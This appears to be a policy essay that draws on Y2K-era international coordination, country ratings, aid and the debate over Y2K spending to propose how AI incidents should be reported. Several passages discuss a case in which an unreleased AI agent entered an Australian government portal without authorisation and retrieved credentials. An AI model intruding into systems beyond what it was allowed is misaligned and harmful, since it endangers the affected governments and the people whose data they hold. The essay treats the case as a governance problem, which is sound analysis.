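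The near-miss answer is less certain than it looks in the table, because the agent got in and nobody averted anything. But if a failed attempt that exposes a wider weakness deserves an alert, a successful one presumably does too.

Exemptions in existing law could reverse this result. Gomez and colleagues propose none of their own, but they discard any incident that the law exempts. If officials read the EU's exclusion of research models as such an exemption, they would discard the Australian case at the second test, before considering harm or other countries. The legal argument over Hugging Face therefore matters well outside Europe.

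The alert remains largely valid when the facts change. OpenAI later admitted that the model had retrieved credentials, which makes the harm somewhat worse but does not change the near-miss answer. OpenAI could have reached that answer in mid-August, when it knew little more than that an agent had entered a foreign government's website.

Gomez and colleagues found no binding AI rule that requires companies to report near misses. GovAI recommends requiring reports of near misses and of incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. With both changes, the law would clearly cover the Australian case. The brief also wants regulators to specify which data developers must keep and to make it easier to tell whose agent is responsible. Without these measures, an affected government may struggle to answer even the question about causation.

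### What Y2K reporting offers

The short form that coordinators filled in would also work well for AI incidents, at least for the first notice. OpenAI has admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings with Australia sooner instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation. Under the code of practice, a company must eventually describe the timeline, the harm, the people affected, the chain of events, the model's part in it, the corrective measures and the root cause. Nobody can supply all of that in two days, and a company that thinks it has to may send nothing. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act explicitly allows an incomplete first report with a full one to follow (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Governments could apply the same rule to general-purpose models and accept one common form, so that a company notifying 20 countries would not have to write 20 different reports.

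A first notice about an AI incident should require only a reasonable suspicion that a model was involved, and the sender should be able to withdraw it later. This rule would follow Japan's in 1999, which required institutions to report any fault that *might* be related to Y2K. The International Y2K Cooperation Center also sent out its alert about dialysis machines before anyone had confirmed the cause.

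Y2K's low threshold for reporting would also work for AI, but only if not every report goes to every country. Dempsey cites one account that puts the number of incidents at AI companies in the tens of thousands. If developers sent all of these to every government, the officials on duty would soon stop reading them. Y2K coordination in effect had separate thresholds for recording a fault and for alerting every country. Countries recorded faults as small as a misprinted train ticket, but only one, in the dialysis machine, led to a worldwide alert.

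AI incidents need to be separated in the same way. A government should hear about any unauthorised entry into a system in its country, even if the AI agent did no damage, because it may need to change passwords. Other countries need to hear only when the same failure could affect them, which is roughly the near-miss test. Developers could put the remaining incidents in a monthly list. They would report more readily if a notice could not count as an admission of wrongdoing, and the Commission has already said that reports on its own template do not.

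The Y2K practice of giving each sector a single colour would not work for AI incidents. A yellow mark for Rwanda's government services was useful to its neighbours because the fault was in Rwanda's own computers. An AI model may be running in a hundred countries at once, so a fault in it is not confined to one country's health or transport sector. Officials elsewhere would need to know which model was involved, what it did and whether they were using it too. Sorting reports by model and type of failure would let them find this out and make it easier to notice that incidents in Canberra and Philadelphia had something in common.

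## Countries that were behind

A warning about an AI incident is useful only if the country receiving it has someone to act on it. A developer is more likely to send one if its home government insists. The United States spent much of 1999 trying to identify countries that were behind with their Y2K preparations, which officials called laggards, and to make them hurry.

### How the United States rated 161 countries

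In November and December 1998, American embassies and consulates filled in a standard survey about their host countries. The questions covered whether the national Y2K programme was effective, how far repairs had got, how heavily the main services relied on computers, and how easily the country might fall into economic or social turmoil. The State Department sent the survey to 260 posts, according to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Staff under the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, analysed the answers alongside information from the World Bank and other sources.

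In February 1999 the department asked its posts to judge how likely failures were in five sectors. Jacquelyn Williams-Bridgers, its inspector general, presented the results to the Senate committee in July. The table shows how many countries her office rated as medium or high risk.

| Sector | Industrialised countries (39) | Developing countries (98) | Former Eastern bloc (24) | All (161) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
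| Telecommunications | 9 | 68 | 14 | 91 |
| Energy | 9 | 64 | 17 | 90 |
| Transport | 12 | 52 | 15 | 79 |
| Water | 9 | 41 | 9 | 59 |
| Finance | 2 | 40 | 12 | 54 |

Outside the industrialised countries, about two thirds were at medium or high risk in both telecommunications and energy.

For most countries, the rating depended on what local officials were willing to tell an embassy. The inspector general's staff had visited 31 places in 24 countries, but even a visit could yield little information. Vietnam's government, for example, treated electrical diagrams and financial figures as state secrets. The staff did learn that one dam supplied about 80 per cent of the country's electricity and used Russian equipment, which probably contained chips that might not be ready for 2000.

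Poor countries were especially hard to rate. Nigeria's telephones, electricity and air traffic control broke down so often that Williams-Bridgers expected Y2K to make little difference to them. The Senate committee had criticised this kind of reasoning in a September report, excerpted at length in *U.S. Senate Y2K Report* (Apatow, 1999). It argued that developing countries had smaller "margins", meaning they might lack the money and engineers to repair a failure that a richer country would fix quickly. The same fault could therefore last much longer in a poor country, even one with fewer computers.

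### Three private rankings

Companies and investors could also consult private rankings. The research firm Gartner sorted countries into four tiers, using information from 15,000 companies in 87 countries. It predicted that 15 per cent of companies and government agencies in the top tier would have at least one failure in a critical system, rising to 66 per cent in the bottom tier. Russia was in the bottom tier and Italy in the second.

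Howard Rubin, a computer scientist at Hunter College, scored 20 countries on their progress against schedule, with 1.00 meaning on time. He gave Russia 0.83. The Netherlands and Australia, which Gartner put in its top tier, got 0.83 and 0.81, and Italy got 0.79. Rubin thought it was virtually impossible to rescue a project that had fallen to 0.75, so small errors in his scores could have changed a country's prospects from poor to hopeless.

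The consultancy Cap Gemini measured companies' Y2K progress by the share of their estimated budgets they had already spent, so companies that underestimated the job looked further along than they were. Between April and October 1998, Spanish companies raised their estimates from 22 to 99 per cent of a year's spending on information technology. Cap Gemini thought they had panicked on first seeing the size of the problem. By this measure, a country could appear to fall behind when its managers began to take Y2K seriously.

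The Senate committee was somewhat sceptical of these forecasts, partly because consultants would not reveal the client information behind them. Where figures were missing, analysts estimated them from data such as the number of computer staff in a country. But the committee also thought imperfect data in early 1999 would be more useful than perfect data a year later. That was reasonable for deciding which countries to ask about first, though the rankings were too crude to show which of two countries near the middle was further behind.

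### Russia, Ukraine and Italy

American officials largely agreed that Russia and Ukraine were behind. Lawrence Gershwin, the national intelligence officer for science and technology, told Congress in October 1999 that widespread failures were highly likely in both countries. According to Nextgov's *CIA concerned about potential Y2K-induced nuclear accident* (1999), he said this increased the risk of an accident at a Soviet-era nuclear plant. Computerworld's *Global Y2K damages to cost $US1.1 trillion* reported that he also expected "significant" failures in China and Indonesia.

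Russia started late. President Boris Yeltsin did not sign a decree calling Y2K a matter of the utmost urgency until June 1999. But some evidence was more reassuring than the ratings. Russia had spare generating capacity, so it could have kept supplying its most important customers even if every nuclear plant had shut down. The US Energy Department had found no Y2K problems in the plants' primary safety systems, although the computers that processed and displayed information for operators were still a concern.

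The Senate committee's September report named Russia, China, Italy and several oil producers as its greatest concerns. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds*, the committee found that Italy had started far later than the rest of western Europe. It was also worried because 11,500 American troops were based there and hundreds of thousands of visitors would be in Rome for the new year. The committee said it weighed strategic and economic importance along with the state of repairs, so Italy's place on the list partly reflected what Americans had at stake there. Gartner had rated Germany and Japan lower than Italy.

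### Travel notices and leave for embassy staff

The State Department used its findings to put pressure on governments as well as to inform travellers. In June 1999 it told its embassies to discuss Y2K with their host governments and explain that it had a duty to warn American citizens of credible and specific threats to their safety. It planned to tell selected governments its concerns in mid-August and to publish notices for travellers in September, about three months after the first conversations. The department hoped this would spur countries to make repairs or at least contingency plans.

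Some officials were still surprised. Shortly before publication, Nextgov's *Y2K global warning* (1999) reported that the department had a list of 53 countries at risk of "unstable conditions", with Russia, China, Japan and Italy at the top. A Japanese official pointed out that a State Department report in July had described Japan as a "no risk" country. Pierluigi D'Aloia, who ran Italy's air traffic control organisation, said that visitors from the US Senate who had seemed highly satisfied with its preparations were "either very good actors or liars".

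The information sheets that the department released on 196 countries on 14 September were milder than the list had suggested. Williams-Bridgers reviewed 29 of them and found 16 too vague to help anyone decide whether to travel. The sheet on Italy was largely "boilerplate". The sheets on Russia and Ukraine described a high risk but only suggested that travellers take the information into account. Indonesia's mentioned a possible long power cut in Jakarta, although the state electricity company had told her staff in August that it had nearly 80 per cent more generating capacity than it needed.

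The inspector general acknowledged that details about a country's readiness could damage its economy, reputation or political stability. But notices vague enough to avoid that damage also gave governments little reason to hurry. Britain's Foreign Office published detailed findings by sector for dozens of countries, so diplomats could evidently say more than the Americans had.

The State Department was less guarded with its own staff. On 29 October it sent a cable that let employees in Moscow and other posts in the former Soviet Union choose to leave for up to 30 days, according to Government Executive's *Federal employees abroad can flee Y2K* (1999). It had already told every embassy to prepare to manage for 30 days without outside supplies. A Russian official would have learned more about Washington's expectations from the cable than from the travel notice.

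It is hard to say how much work any of this prompted. In September Senator Christopher Dodd, the Senate committee's vice-chairman, said that many of the countries he worried about, a list that included China, Japan, Russia and Italy, were "moving more aggressively and catching up" (HPCwire, 1999). But the deadline was getting closer, and governments would probably have sped up anyway.

### Investors, tourists and the coordinators' complaint

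Private decisions may have hurt the countries that were behind more than official notices did. Several Asian airlines decided to route their flights to Europe around Indian airspace. Gershwin expected some foreign governments and businesses to move money to the United States for safety. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (IYCC) later found that in many places fewer tourists than expected had travelled for the millennium, though it did not say how much of the shortfall was due to Y2K.

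A poor rating could drive away investors and tourists even if it was wrong, which is partly why national coordinators resented outsiders who dismissed their reports as self-serving. Japan had good reason to object. When the inspector general's staff visited in May 1999, they found that ministries and companies had been working quietly towards readiness but until recently had published little about it in English. Four months later, Japan was still near the top of the State Department's reported list. The IYCC concluded that coordinators needed to get readable English versions of their reports to influential people abroad. Some countries may have been rated poorly simply because the raters could not read their reports.

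The outsiders were right to discount official assurances, but they had too little information to know by how much. At a UN conference of national coordinators, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem noted that public accounts of readiness were always rosier than what coordinators told one another in private. After the rollover, 32 countries, including Australia, Canada and Germany, reported no incidents on the IYCC's website, although reliable news services had found many there. In its final report, the committee acknowledged that it had predicted too much disruption abroad, partly because little was known about how automated other countries' power and telephone systems were.

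### Nigeria's telephone operators and the Suez Canal

Disconnection was the harshest pressure put on those who were behind. On 31 December 1999, some private telephone operators in Nigeria were cut off because their systems were not ready for 2000. By 2 January, some had complied and been reconnected, according to the International Y2K Cooperation Center. The Center's list does not give the number of operators or say who ordered the disconnection.

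Cutting off these operators protected the rest of the network from faulty equipment and gave them a strong reason to finish their repairs, since they presumably lost income every hour they were disconnected. They knew what they had to do to be reconnected, and somebody could check that they had done it. The disruption to everyone else was probably modest, because it was a holiday weekend and Nigerians were used to telephone failures.

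Nigeria was dealing with companies inside its own borders, while Egypt planned a gentler measure that would also affect foreigners. The Suez Canal Authority intended to keep the canal clear of ships from about 11 p.m. on 31 December until early the next morning, while its pilots inspected the navigation and other systems of ships in transit. Because Egypt could check the ships itself, it did not need to know whether their home countries had good Y2K programmes.

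### Aid, loans and Russian nuclear plants

Rich countries gave more than $100 million in direct aid for Y2K projects in poorer countries, through the World Bank, the United Nations Development Programme and other channels. The World Bank lent another $169 million. Together, the aid and loans came to a little over 0.1 per cent of the estimated $200 billion that private organisations spent on Y2K worldwide. The IYCC thought the aid and loans, along with governments' own money, had been enough to deal with most of the poorer countries' critical systems.

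The $100 million could not have paid for everything. Ethiopia estimated that its repairs would cost $18.7 million, and the money would have covered about five programmes of that size. The United States committed $15.75 million to Egypt alone, for power, telephones, health, water and aviation. The inspector general described Egypt's programme as well organised, so this aid went to a country that could use it quickly rather than to one of the worst prepared, which was probably sensible with only months left.

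An official in one former Eastern bloc country told the American embassy that the country knew how to fix its systems but couldn't afford to. In Kazakhstan, the Ekibastuz-2 power station had no money to replace its computers, so from 1 January its staff controlled the plant by hand, with 250 devices to manage in each power unit.

Donors had a particular reason to help with Russia's nuclear plants, because an accident there could harm people in other countries. The US Energy Department, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Science and Technology Center all assisted with repairs, and visiting engineers could look at the equipment themselves, which they could not do through a survey. Y2K work in Russia's nuclear industry continued into 2000, and in February the IYCC was working with the European Commission and the World Bank to support it.

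### The standby network

No country needed the standby network of the G8, other donor governments, the UN, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund, so nobody found out whether it would have worked.

There was some reason to doubt that foreign help would reach the countries that were behind. Every donor had its own rollover on the same weekend and would have wanted to keep engineers and generators at home until it knew its own services were safe. The Pentagon had mobile communications, generators and water purification equipment, but planned to keep them for its bases in the United States and abroad. In a message that Nextgov quoted, its Joint Staff told commanders not to compromise their readiness for war to help civilian authorities. Requests for help had to go through the State Department, not to a local commander.

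These precautions were reasonable for one country to take. But if several donors had taken them, a poor country whose power failed on 1 January might have waited some time for a generator.

### AI laggards that need help

A country could be called an AI laggard if it lacks the people and equipment to respond to incidents, or if it is home to AI developers but imposes weak requirements on them.

Countries with too few people to respond to AI incidents are in much the same position as countries that were behind on Y2K preparations in 1999. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, assessed how ready 24 countries were to deal with risks from advanced AI. About 40 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for responding to incidents and learning from them. Fewer than 30 per cent had such arrangements for notifying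 other countries and holding joint exercises, and about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. High-income countries were generally better prepared.

These findings need some of the same caution as the Y2K ratings. Qiao and colleagues used public information, so a country that had published a good plan but never rehearsed it might look better than one that kept its arrangements private. Only three of the 24 countries were low- or lower-middle-income. The contributors included people from Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei, which have an interest in how governments regulate AI. Qiao and colleagues say that their assessment is not a ranking, which spares governments some embarrassment but also gives them less reason to improve.

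Aid and training would help these countries. Services Australia had analysts who could work through the night once they knew of the intrusion. A small ministry elsewhere might have one person running its website and no records from two months earlier to search. Donors could pay to store the ministry's server records for longer and to train that person to look for the addresses an AI agent had used. They could also fund a shared response team for several small countries, much as the Caribbean coordinators worked together on shipping and food.

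The main difference from 1999 is that responding to AI incidents has no end date. A Y2K grant could finish the job by paying to replace a computer, but a response team needs salaries every year, and trained staff may leave for better-paid jobs. Donors would probably help more by promising a smaller yearly sum for ten years than by offering a single large grant.

Unlike its Y2K predecessor, a standby network for AI incidents could practise on small ones, because they happen often enough. Its members could start by helping a country examine a minor intrusion, and learn how long they took to arrive and whether they had the right to look at the records. Donors would also be less likely to need all their own experts at the same time, although a flaw in widely used software could still cause that.

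### Countries that host developers

A country that neglected Y2K put its own banks and power stations at risk first. Help and information were so effective together because most governments wanted to fix the problem once they understood it. With AI, the country that hosts a developer receives the investment, jobs and tax revenue, while much of the harm from a badly supervised model may fall on people abroad. Its government may therefore understand the risk and still prefer light rules.

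The United States, which did much of the rating in 1999, partly fits this description. Its laws probably did not oblige OpenAI to report the intrusion in Australia. American developers' models have also caused trouble at home, as the Philadelphia police found, so the government has some reason of its own to act, but less than it had to repair its air traffic control system before 2000.

An unflattering rating would therefore have less effect. Italy worried about its reputation because visitors might stay away from Rome. Few people would cancel a trip to San Francisco because the US had weak rules on reporting AI incidents, and some investors might prefer a country that required less of its developers. Readiness scores can also miss the problem, since none of the 22 indicators Qiao and colleagues used measures the harm a country's developers cause elsewhere. A country with capable institutions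 at home could score well even if its companies failed to warn anyone abroad.

Access to a market is a more promising source of pressure. The European Union can place duties on an American company that sells its models in Europe, whatever American law requires. Other governments could require any company that sells an AI product in their country to report unauthorised entry by any of its models, including unreleased ones, into computers there. This would avoid the argument over whether a research model is on the market. Egypt's plan for the Suez Canal similarly required shipowners to deal with the canal's pilots, even if the ship's home country had required nothing of them.

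The condition would work best for obtaining information, such as prompt notices, preserved logs and answers to an investigator's questions. It would be less effective at changing how a developer trains its models, because officials abroad could not easily check the training. Its effect also depends on the size of the market. A developer might accept the European Union's terms but leave a country of two million people, and its agents could still enter that country's websites afterwards.

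Small countries would do better to agree on one condition and apply it together. The regional Y2K groups organised within months, which is encouraging, but they exchanged advice and did not have to enforce a trade rule against a powerful country. The developer's home government might call the condition a trade barrier and retaliate. That objection would be harder to sustain if the condition required only notices and evidence about incidents in the countries applying it.

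### The cost of cutting off a model

The last resort would be to disconnect a developer's models, as Nigeria disconnected its telephone operators. When Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, their residents could turn to other chatbots. Blocking a model that hospitals, banks and software companies had built into their daily work would be far more disruptive. Many organisations might not know they relied on it, because it could be inside another supplier's product.

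Blocking a model may also fail to stop the harm. If Australia had blocked ChatGPT in June 2026, the agent that entered the Services Australia portal could still have got in, because it was an unreleased model running on OpenAI's own systems. Keeping it out would have required filtering its traffic, but officials did not yet know it was there. Blocking customers would, however, have put commercial pressure on OpenAI.

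Blocking a model could even weaken a country's defences. If the government's own security staff used that model, they would have to look for another in the middle of an incident, as Hugging Face's staff had to do in July.

A threat to disconnect is believable only if the country could manage without the model. Governments could ask hospitals, banks and other critical services to list the models they depend on and practise switching to others, much as American embassies prepared to operate on their own for 30 days. Before blocking everyone's access, governments could take smaller steps, such as suspending new government contracts with the company or barring its agents from official websites.

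The conditions for reconnection would matter as much as the threat. Nigeria's operators could return within two days because they knew what was wrong with their systems and could fix it. A government could similarly demand something an AI developer could do in days, such as stopping a particular training run or handing over the records of an intrusion. If it instead demanded proof that the model was safe, the block might last for years, and the country would probably give in before the company did.

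## What the quiet rollover does and does not show

On 4 January 2000, while other coordinators were reporting small invoicing problems, Mexico's coordinator reported, as a new problem, that people had begun to call Y2K "much ado about nothing", according to minutes kept by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Such criticism had started in the United States within hours of the rollover, and *Feds now find themselves defending success on Y2K* (Dorobek, 2000) describes officials hurrying to answer it.

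If the critics were right, there is little point in copying the methods of 1999. But people who say that Y2K coordination "worked" are usually making three claims: that the danger was serious, that repairs averted it, and that international coordination added something to the repairs. Someone could accept that banks had to repair their software and still think that the IYCC made no difference.

### How much a quiet night can prove

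Suppose that in 1999 someone thought the danger was as likely to be real as imaginary. Suppose also that, if it was real, repairs had a nine in ten chance of preventing visible trouble, and that an imaginary danger would certainly cause none. (These numbers are only for illustration.) After a quiet night, the chance that the danger had been real is

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.45 ÷ 0.95, or about 47 per cent.

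This person started at 50 per cent and has learned almost nothing. A quiet night in a country that made no repairs would be far stronger evidence that the danger was imaginary. If a real danger had only a one in ten chance of leaving such a country undisturbed, the same sum would put the probability that the danger was real at 0.05 ÷ 0.55, or about 9 per cent.

This is why successful prevention looks like a false alarm, and why the argument over whether the Y2K work was needed has always come back to the countries and businesses that seemed to have done very little.

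### John Quiggin's case against the spending

John Quiggin, an economist at the University of Queensland, argued in newspaper columns in 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. He set out the full case in *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin, 2005). He thought that some repairs had prevented minor problems but that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted.

Quiggin's main example is Italy, a rich and heavily computerised country. Its official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the body's head estimated that only 15 per cent of Italians knew what the millennium bug was. Italy repaired only critical systems, and most advocates of a serious effort thought even those repairs were inadequate. Quiggin also wrote that eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, and that many small businesses and schools in English-speaking countries did nothing. All of them had few problems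 or none, whereas Australia spent 12 billion Australian dollars on Y2K, by the official estimate.

Quiggin also argued that governments could have known this in advance. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year during 1999, and Gartner had predicted that 35 per cent of failures would occur in 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had reportedly failed in 1999, he reasoned that the best forecast for 2000 was also zero, even without further repairs. Governments could then have kept working on the few systems that must never stop and repaired the rest only if they broke, an approach called "fix on failure".

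Quiggin attributed the spending to the incentives of the people who approved it. A manager who advised waiting would save the organisation some money if nothing happened but take the blame if something did, while one who repaired everything was safe either way, because people would credit a quiet January to the repairs. Fear of lawsuits added to the pressure to repair everything, and Quiggin thought it helped explain why the panic was confined to English-speaking countries.

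Some officials had doubts at the time. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reported that Australia's Treasury was puzzled to see Germany and Japan rated high risk, and thought the greatest immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence.

The research firm IDC interviewed 10,000 companies in 17 countries and concluded that the world had overspent by $66 billion to $76 billion, according to Accountancy Age's *World has massively overspent on millennium bug ‘hype tax’, claim researchers*. IDC's team leader said that the experience of Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam gave a reasonably good idea of what would have happened if countries such as the US and Sweden had prepared less. Basil Logan, who chaired New Zealand's Y2K commission, told Barton that this logic was flawed because the economies of Russia, Bulgaria and Vietnam depended much less on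 technology.

The waste IDC alleged was a smaller share of the spending than the phrase "hype tax" suggests. The firm had estimated the total worldwide cost at $320 billion, so the alleged waste was between 21 and 24 per cent of it. Even one of the best-known critics apparently thought more than three quarters of the spending was reasonable.

### The spending index

The International Y2K Cooperation Center replied that countries' spending had differed much less than people supposed. Its Y2K Spending Index covered 50 countries and adjusted each one's spending for the number of automated systems it had. Nobody had reliable counts of those systems, so the IYCC used telephone lines as a substitute. Thomas reproduces its explanation, with three examples:

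| Country | Y2K spending, 1999 | Telephone lines, 1997 | Spending per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $34 billion | 172 million | about $195 |
| Italy | $2.5 billion | 26 million | $97 |
| Venezuela | $100 million | 2.6 million | $38 |

The adjustment makes a large difference to these three. The United States spent 340 times as much as Venezuela in total, but only about five times as much per line. Across all 50 countries, however, the index still varies by a factor of 159, from $2 in Bulgaria to $318 in Sweden.

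The real gap may have been wider. The United States spent about $100 billion on Y2K in all, so the $34 billion seems to cover only 1999. Dividing the full amount by the same number of lines gives about $580 per line. Late starters did most of their work in 1999, so an index that leaves out the earlier years mainly understates spending by countries that started early.

The spending figures also came from IDC, which used its research to argue the opposite case. The Swedish government's Y2K commission found that international research firms' reports on costs and readiness, including those on Sweden, rested on partly flimsy evidence (2000-delegationen, *2000-säkringen i Sverige*, 2000). The commission did not name the firms, but its finding is a reason not to put much weight on Sweden's exact place at the top.

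The IYCC then argued that countries with more telephones per person had generally spent more on each system because their systems were more interconnected and harder to repair. That may be true, but richer countries also have more to spend, more consultants and often more lawyers, and the index cannot separate the effects of these from the effect of greater need.

It does weaken two of Quiggin's points. The biggest spender was not an English-speaking country, which is hard to reconcile with a panic confined to English-speaking countries. Italy spent about half as much per line as the United States in 1999, so it is not an example of a country that did nothing. Bulgaria is a much better example for the sceptics. It had a national coordinator but very little money, spending $2 a line, and on 4 January it reported that it had no Y2K problems and that its banking system was working normally.

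### Which of the other replies can be checked

Umpleby (2001), in *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly*, offers another explanation for Italy. At a conference of Y2K managers in late January 2000, he learned that multinational companies had begun early to repair their own equipment abroad and work with the local utilities they relied on. Italy's coordinator had no office, staff or budget for several months. When the coordinator finally asked the main utilities about their systems, they answered, "It's been fixed." Motorola, for example, paid for overtime support that helped keep Italy's paging and radio networks running over the New Year, according to *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*.

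If this is right, Italy had made many of its repairs without its government knowing. The utilities' maintenance records and the multinationals' invoices could have confirmed it. Without them, the explanation depends largely on the word of people who had worked on Y2K.

A more general reply is that many countries relied less on computers. Koskinen told the Office of International Information Programs that power and telephone systems in much of the developing world turned out to be analogue, with gauges instead of digital displays. The IYCC had already forecast before the rollover that "the limited use of digital controls in most infrastructures" would help keep the effects moderate, according to E-Commerce Times. Engineers could have tested the claim by listing the equipment in a sample of power stations. It probably holds better for Bulgaria than for Italy, a case in which Quiggin called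 it absurd. He added that countries with older computers should have had more trouble, because the fault was most common in old mainframe programs.

Some analysts had misjudged these countries. When the IYCC forecast limited disruption, an analyst at Giga Information Group called it "ridiculous" to think Italy and Spain were suddenly ready, according to Computerworld's *Y2K glitches likely, impact limited*. The IYCC's forecast was better than the analyst's, but so was Quiggin's, which rested on quite different reasons.

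Late starters also paid less because repair tools had improved and others had already done much of the testing. Quiggin objected that if engineers really had to check each device separately, nobody could have reused the results, and that if the results could be reused, Australia should have waited and used them too. The first argument is weak because a test of one device applied to every unaltered copy of it. The second is harder to dismiss because, although Australia's banks could not have put off years of work until 1999, many of its smaller offices probably could have.

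The two remaining replies concern the night itself. Organisations had switched off a lot of equipment, and Umpleby mentions a report that electricity use was a third of normal, though he does not say in which country. Some generating equipment failed, but demand was so low that other plants could cover for it. Grid operators record demand continuously, so this is among the easiest replies to check, but it explains only the holiday weekend, because most offices and factories were open again by 4 January.

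Failures that nobody made public are the hardest to assess. Everyone agrees, in the minutes of the coordinators' calls and the later reports, that there were many. The American government's final report, which Quiggin quotes, cited surveys in which over 70 per cent of companies had already had Y2K faults before the rollover, almost all of them unknown to the public. This supports the claim that the fault was common, but it also supports Quiggin, since companies that fixed their faults before customers noticed were successfully fixing on failure.

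### Faults that engineers found, and faults they missed

Better evidence comes from systems that somebody tested or failed to repair. Thomas describes three cases. In mid-1998 a Swedish nuclear utility set its reactor's computers forward to 1 January 2000. The computers could not recognise the date and shut the reactor down. Britain's defence ministry found that its Rapier anti-aircraft missiles would not have fired. When engineers ran the same kind of test on the systems of London's Millennium Dome, the error messages scrolled off the screen too fast to read. According to Koskinen, Los Angeles County estimated that about 60 per cent of its computerised systems would have stopped.

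The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that 35 per cent of the defence ministry's 1,700 or so critical systems needed repairs, and 18 per cent needed major work. It also reports that the tax authority spent £30 million on Y2K and estimated that a failure of its main collection systems could have cost up to £300 million. If that figure is right and the repairs removed the risk entirely, they were worth making as long as the chance of such a failure without them was above 10 per cent, which seems very likely for a large system full of dates.

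These tests showed that systems would have failed, but not how much harm would have followed. Systems that were left unrepaired give better evidence of the harm. By mid-February 2000, contractors for Medicare, the American public health insurance programme, had received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099. Willemssen reported for the GAO that most came from health care providers that had not upgraded their software. The contractors sent the claims back, so fixing the fault only after it appeared meant a delay for the providers.

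A British case turned out much worse. Nine hospitals used a program called PathLAN to help estimate the risk that a pregnant woman's baby would have Down's syndrome. From January 2000 it miscalculated the women's dates of birth. More than 150 women received wrong results, and the program told some who were at high risk that they needed no further tests. It went on until a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the condition. Fix on failure depends on somebody noticing the failure, and nobody could see this one by looking at the screen. (The intrusion into the Australian portal in 2026 was similar in this respect.)

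The view of the Swedish commission, 2000-delegationen, seems about right. It concluded that the threat was real, and reported that banks and large companies thought they could have kept going for only a few days, or a week at best, without the repairs. But it had also asked repeatedly about embedded chips, and nobody could show it a major fault in one. The claim that the threat was real therefore holds for financial and administrative software, but is much weaker for power stations and lifts. Repairs prevented failures at the large organisations that fixed such software, but in many other places there was little to prevent.

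In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years after the rollover, Quiggin accepts that some critical systems needed special attention. So he disagrees with the engineers mostly about how many systems needed it.

### Who judged the programmes

Nearly everyone who called the effort a success had taken part in it:

- The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem judged that "the level of effort was justified". It had held 35 hearings to press for that effort, and its final report has a section on its own contributions.
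- The GAO had issued more than 160 reports and statements advising agencies on Y2K. For its final review it collected formal lessons from nine of 24 agencies, and did not check whether they were valid.
- The British review, which declared that "the hard work paid off", relied on departments' reviews of their own programmes.
- Thomas had led Deloitte's Y2K services and later audited the programme of Britain's air traffic controllers.

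These people also knew the systems best, and many of the faults they described are specific enough to believe. The Swedish commission was judging its own work too, but it is somewhat more credible because it admitted that people had exaggerated the danger from chips and that self-reporting by agencies had been unsatisfactory. The critics also had a stake in the outcome. Quiggin had published his prediction before the rollover and had a reputation to defend.

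The Y2K effort lacked an evaluation by someone with no stake in the answer. Australia accounted for its programme in a 17-page report and a press release, neither of which compared costs and benefits. In his later essay, Quiggin says there was almost no serious peer-reviewed research on the question.

### What international coordination added

The third claim has the least evidence. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem wrote that the IYCC "probably" helped countries catch up, especially late starters. 2000-delegationen reported a common view that cross-border cooperation explained why so few faults came from countries thought far behind. But it said much of this contact was informal, and engineers in Stockholm and Oslo could have telephoned one another without a centre in Washington.

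Italy complicates the argument for both sides. According to Umpleby, its government learned about Y2K from the UN conference of December 1998, so coordination reached a country that needed it. But the utilities were repairing their systems anyway, with help from companies that had their own reasons to want the work done.

The ideal comparison would be between the real 1999 and one without the IYCC. The nearest substitute is to compare countries that took part with those that stayed out, but the latter were not a random selection. Many were poor or isolated and had fewer computers to fail, so we could learn little from a quiet January there about the value of taking part. Other conditions were also changing while the IYCC worked. On the 4 January call, someone observed that the situation could have been very different if the date had come six months earlier. The IYCC was busy during those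 six months, but repair tools were also improving and multinationals were pressing their suppliers.

We can be confident that coordination moved information faster, because there are direct records of this, such as the alert about the dialysis machine. It probably also saved late starters some months of work, though nobody has measured this. There is no good evidence that it prevented a serious failure.

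Weak evidence may still be enough to justify a cheap institution. The IYCC's budget was about $1 million, and private organisations spent an estimated $200 billion on Y2K. If the centre saved them 1/200,000 of that, it covered its cost. Even if its true cost was 50 times higher, counting conferences and borrowed staff, saving them 1/4,000 would have been enough. The same evidence would not justify an expensive permanent institution, or one with powers to compel.

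### Records an AI response body should keep

The coordinators saw they would need proof. On the same call, the American participant described an effort to gather information from business partners on what would have happened without repairs, and the Dutch participant proposed exchanging statistics. McConnell suggested bringing in independent evaluators from universities. He also wanted a report by early February if possible, but someone doubted that four weeks was long enough to produce a credible one. By the time the IYCC published its report on 16 February, after four outside reviewers had commented on drafts, it was too late to collect anything that nobody had recorded at the time.

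A body that responds to AI incidents would have an advantage, because incidents recur and it can compare one year with another. It would need to start keeping records before its first success:

- **Forecasts.** Before acting on a danger, staff should write down what they expect to happen with and without their help, and how likely each outcome is. A dated forecast is much harder to adjust afterwards.
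- **The unrepaired version.** When a developer corrects a model, it should keep the old version in isolation and let testers run both on the same tasks. If the old one breaks into simulated websites and the new one does not, the repair did something, even if no incident follows. The test would not be perfect, since a model may behave differently outside it.
- **What each warning changed.** The body should log when it sent a warning, when someone read it, what they did, and whether they already knew. The last point would have settled much of the argument about the IYCC.
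- **Search effort.** A count of incidents is of little use without a note of how many logs people examined to find them.
- **Costs.** Members should agree on what to include from the start. Estimates of American spending on Y2K ran from about $100 billion to $225 billion, partly because nobody had.
- **False alarms.** Warnings that proved unnecessary belong in the record, with the time and money they cost.

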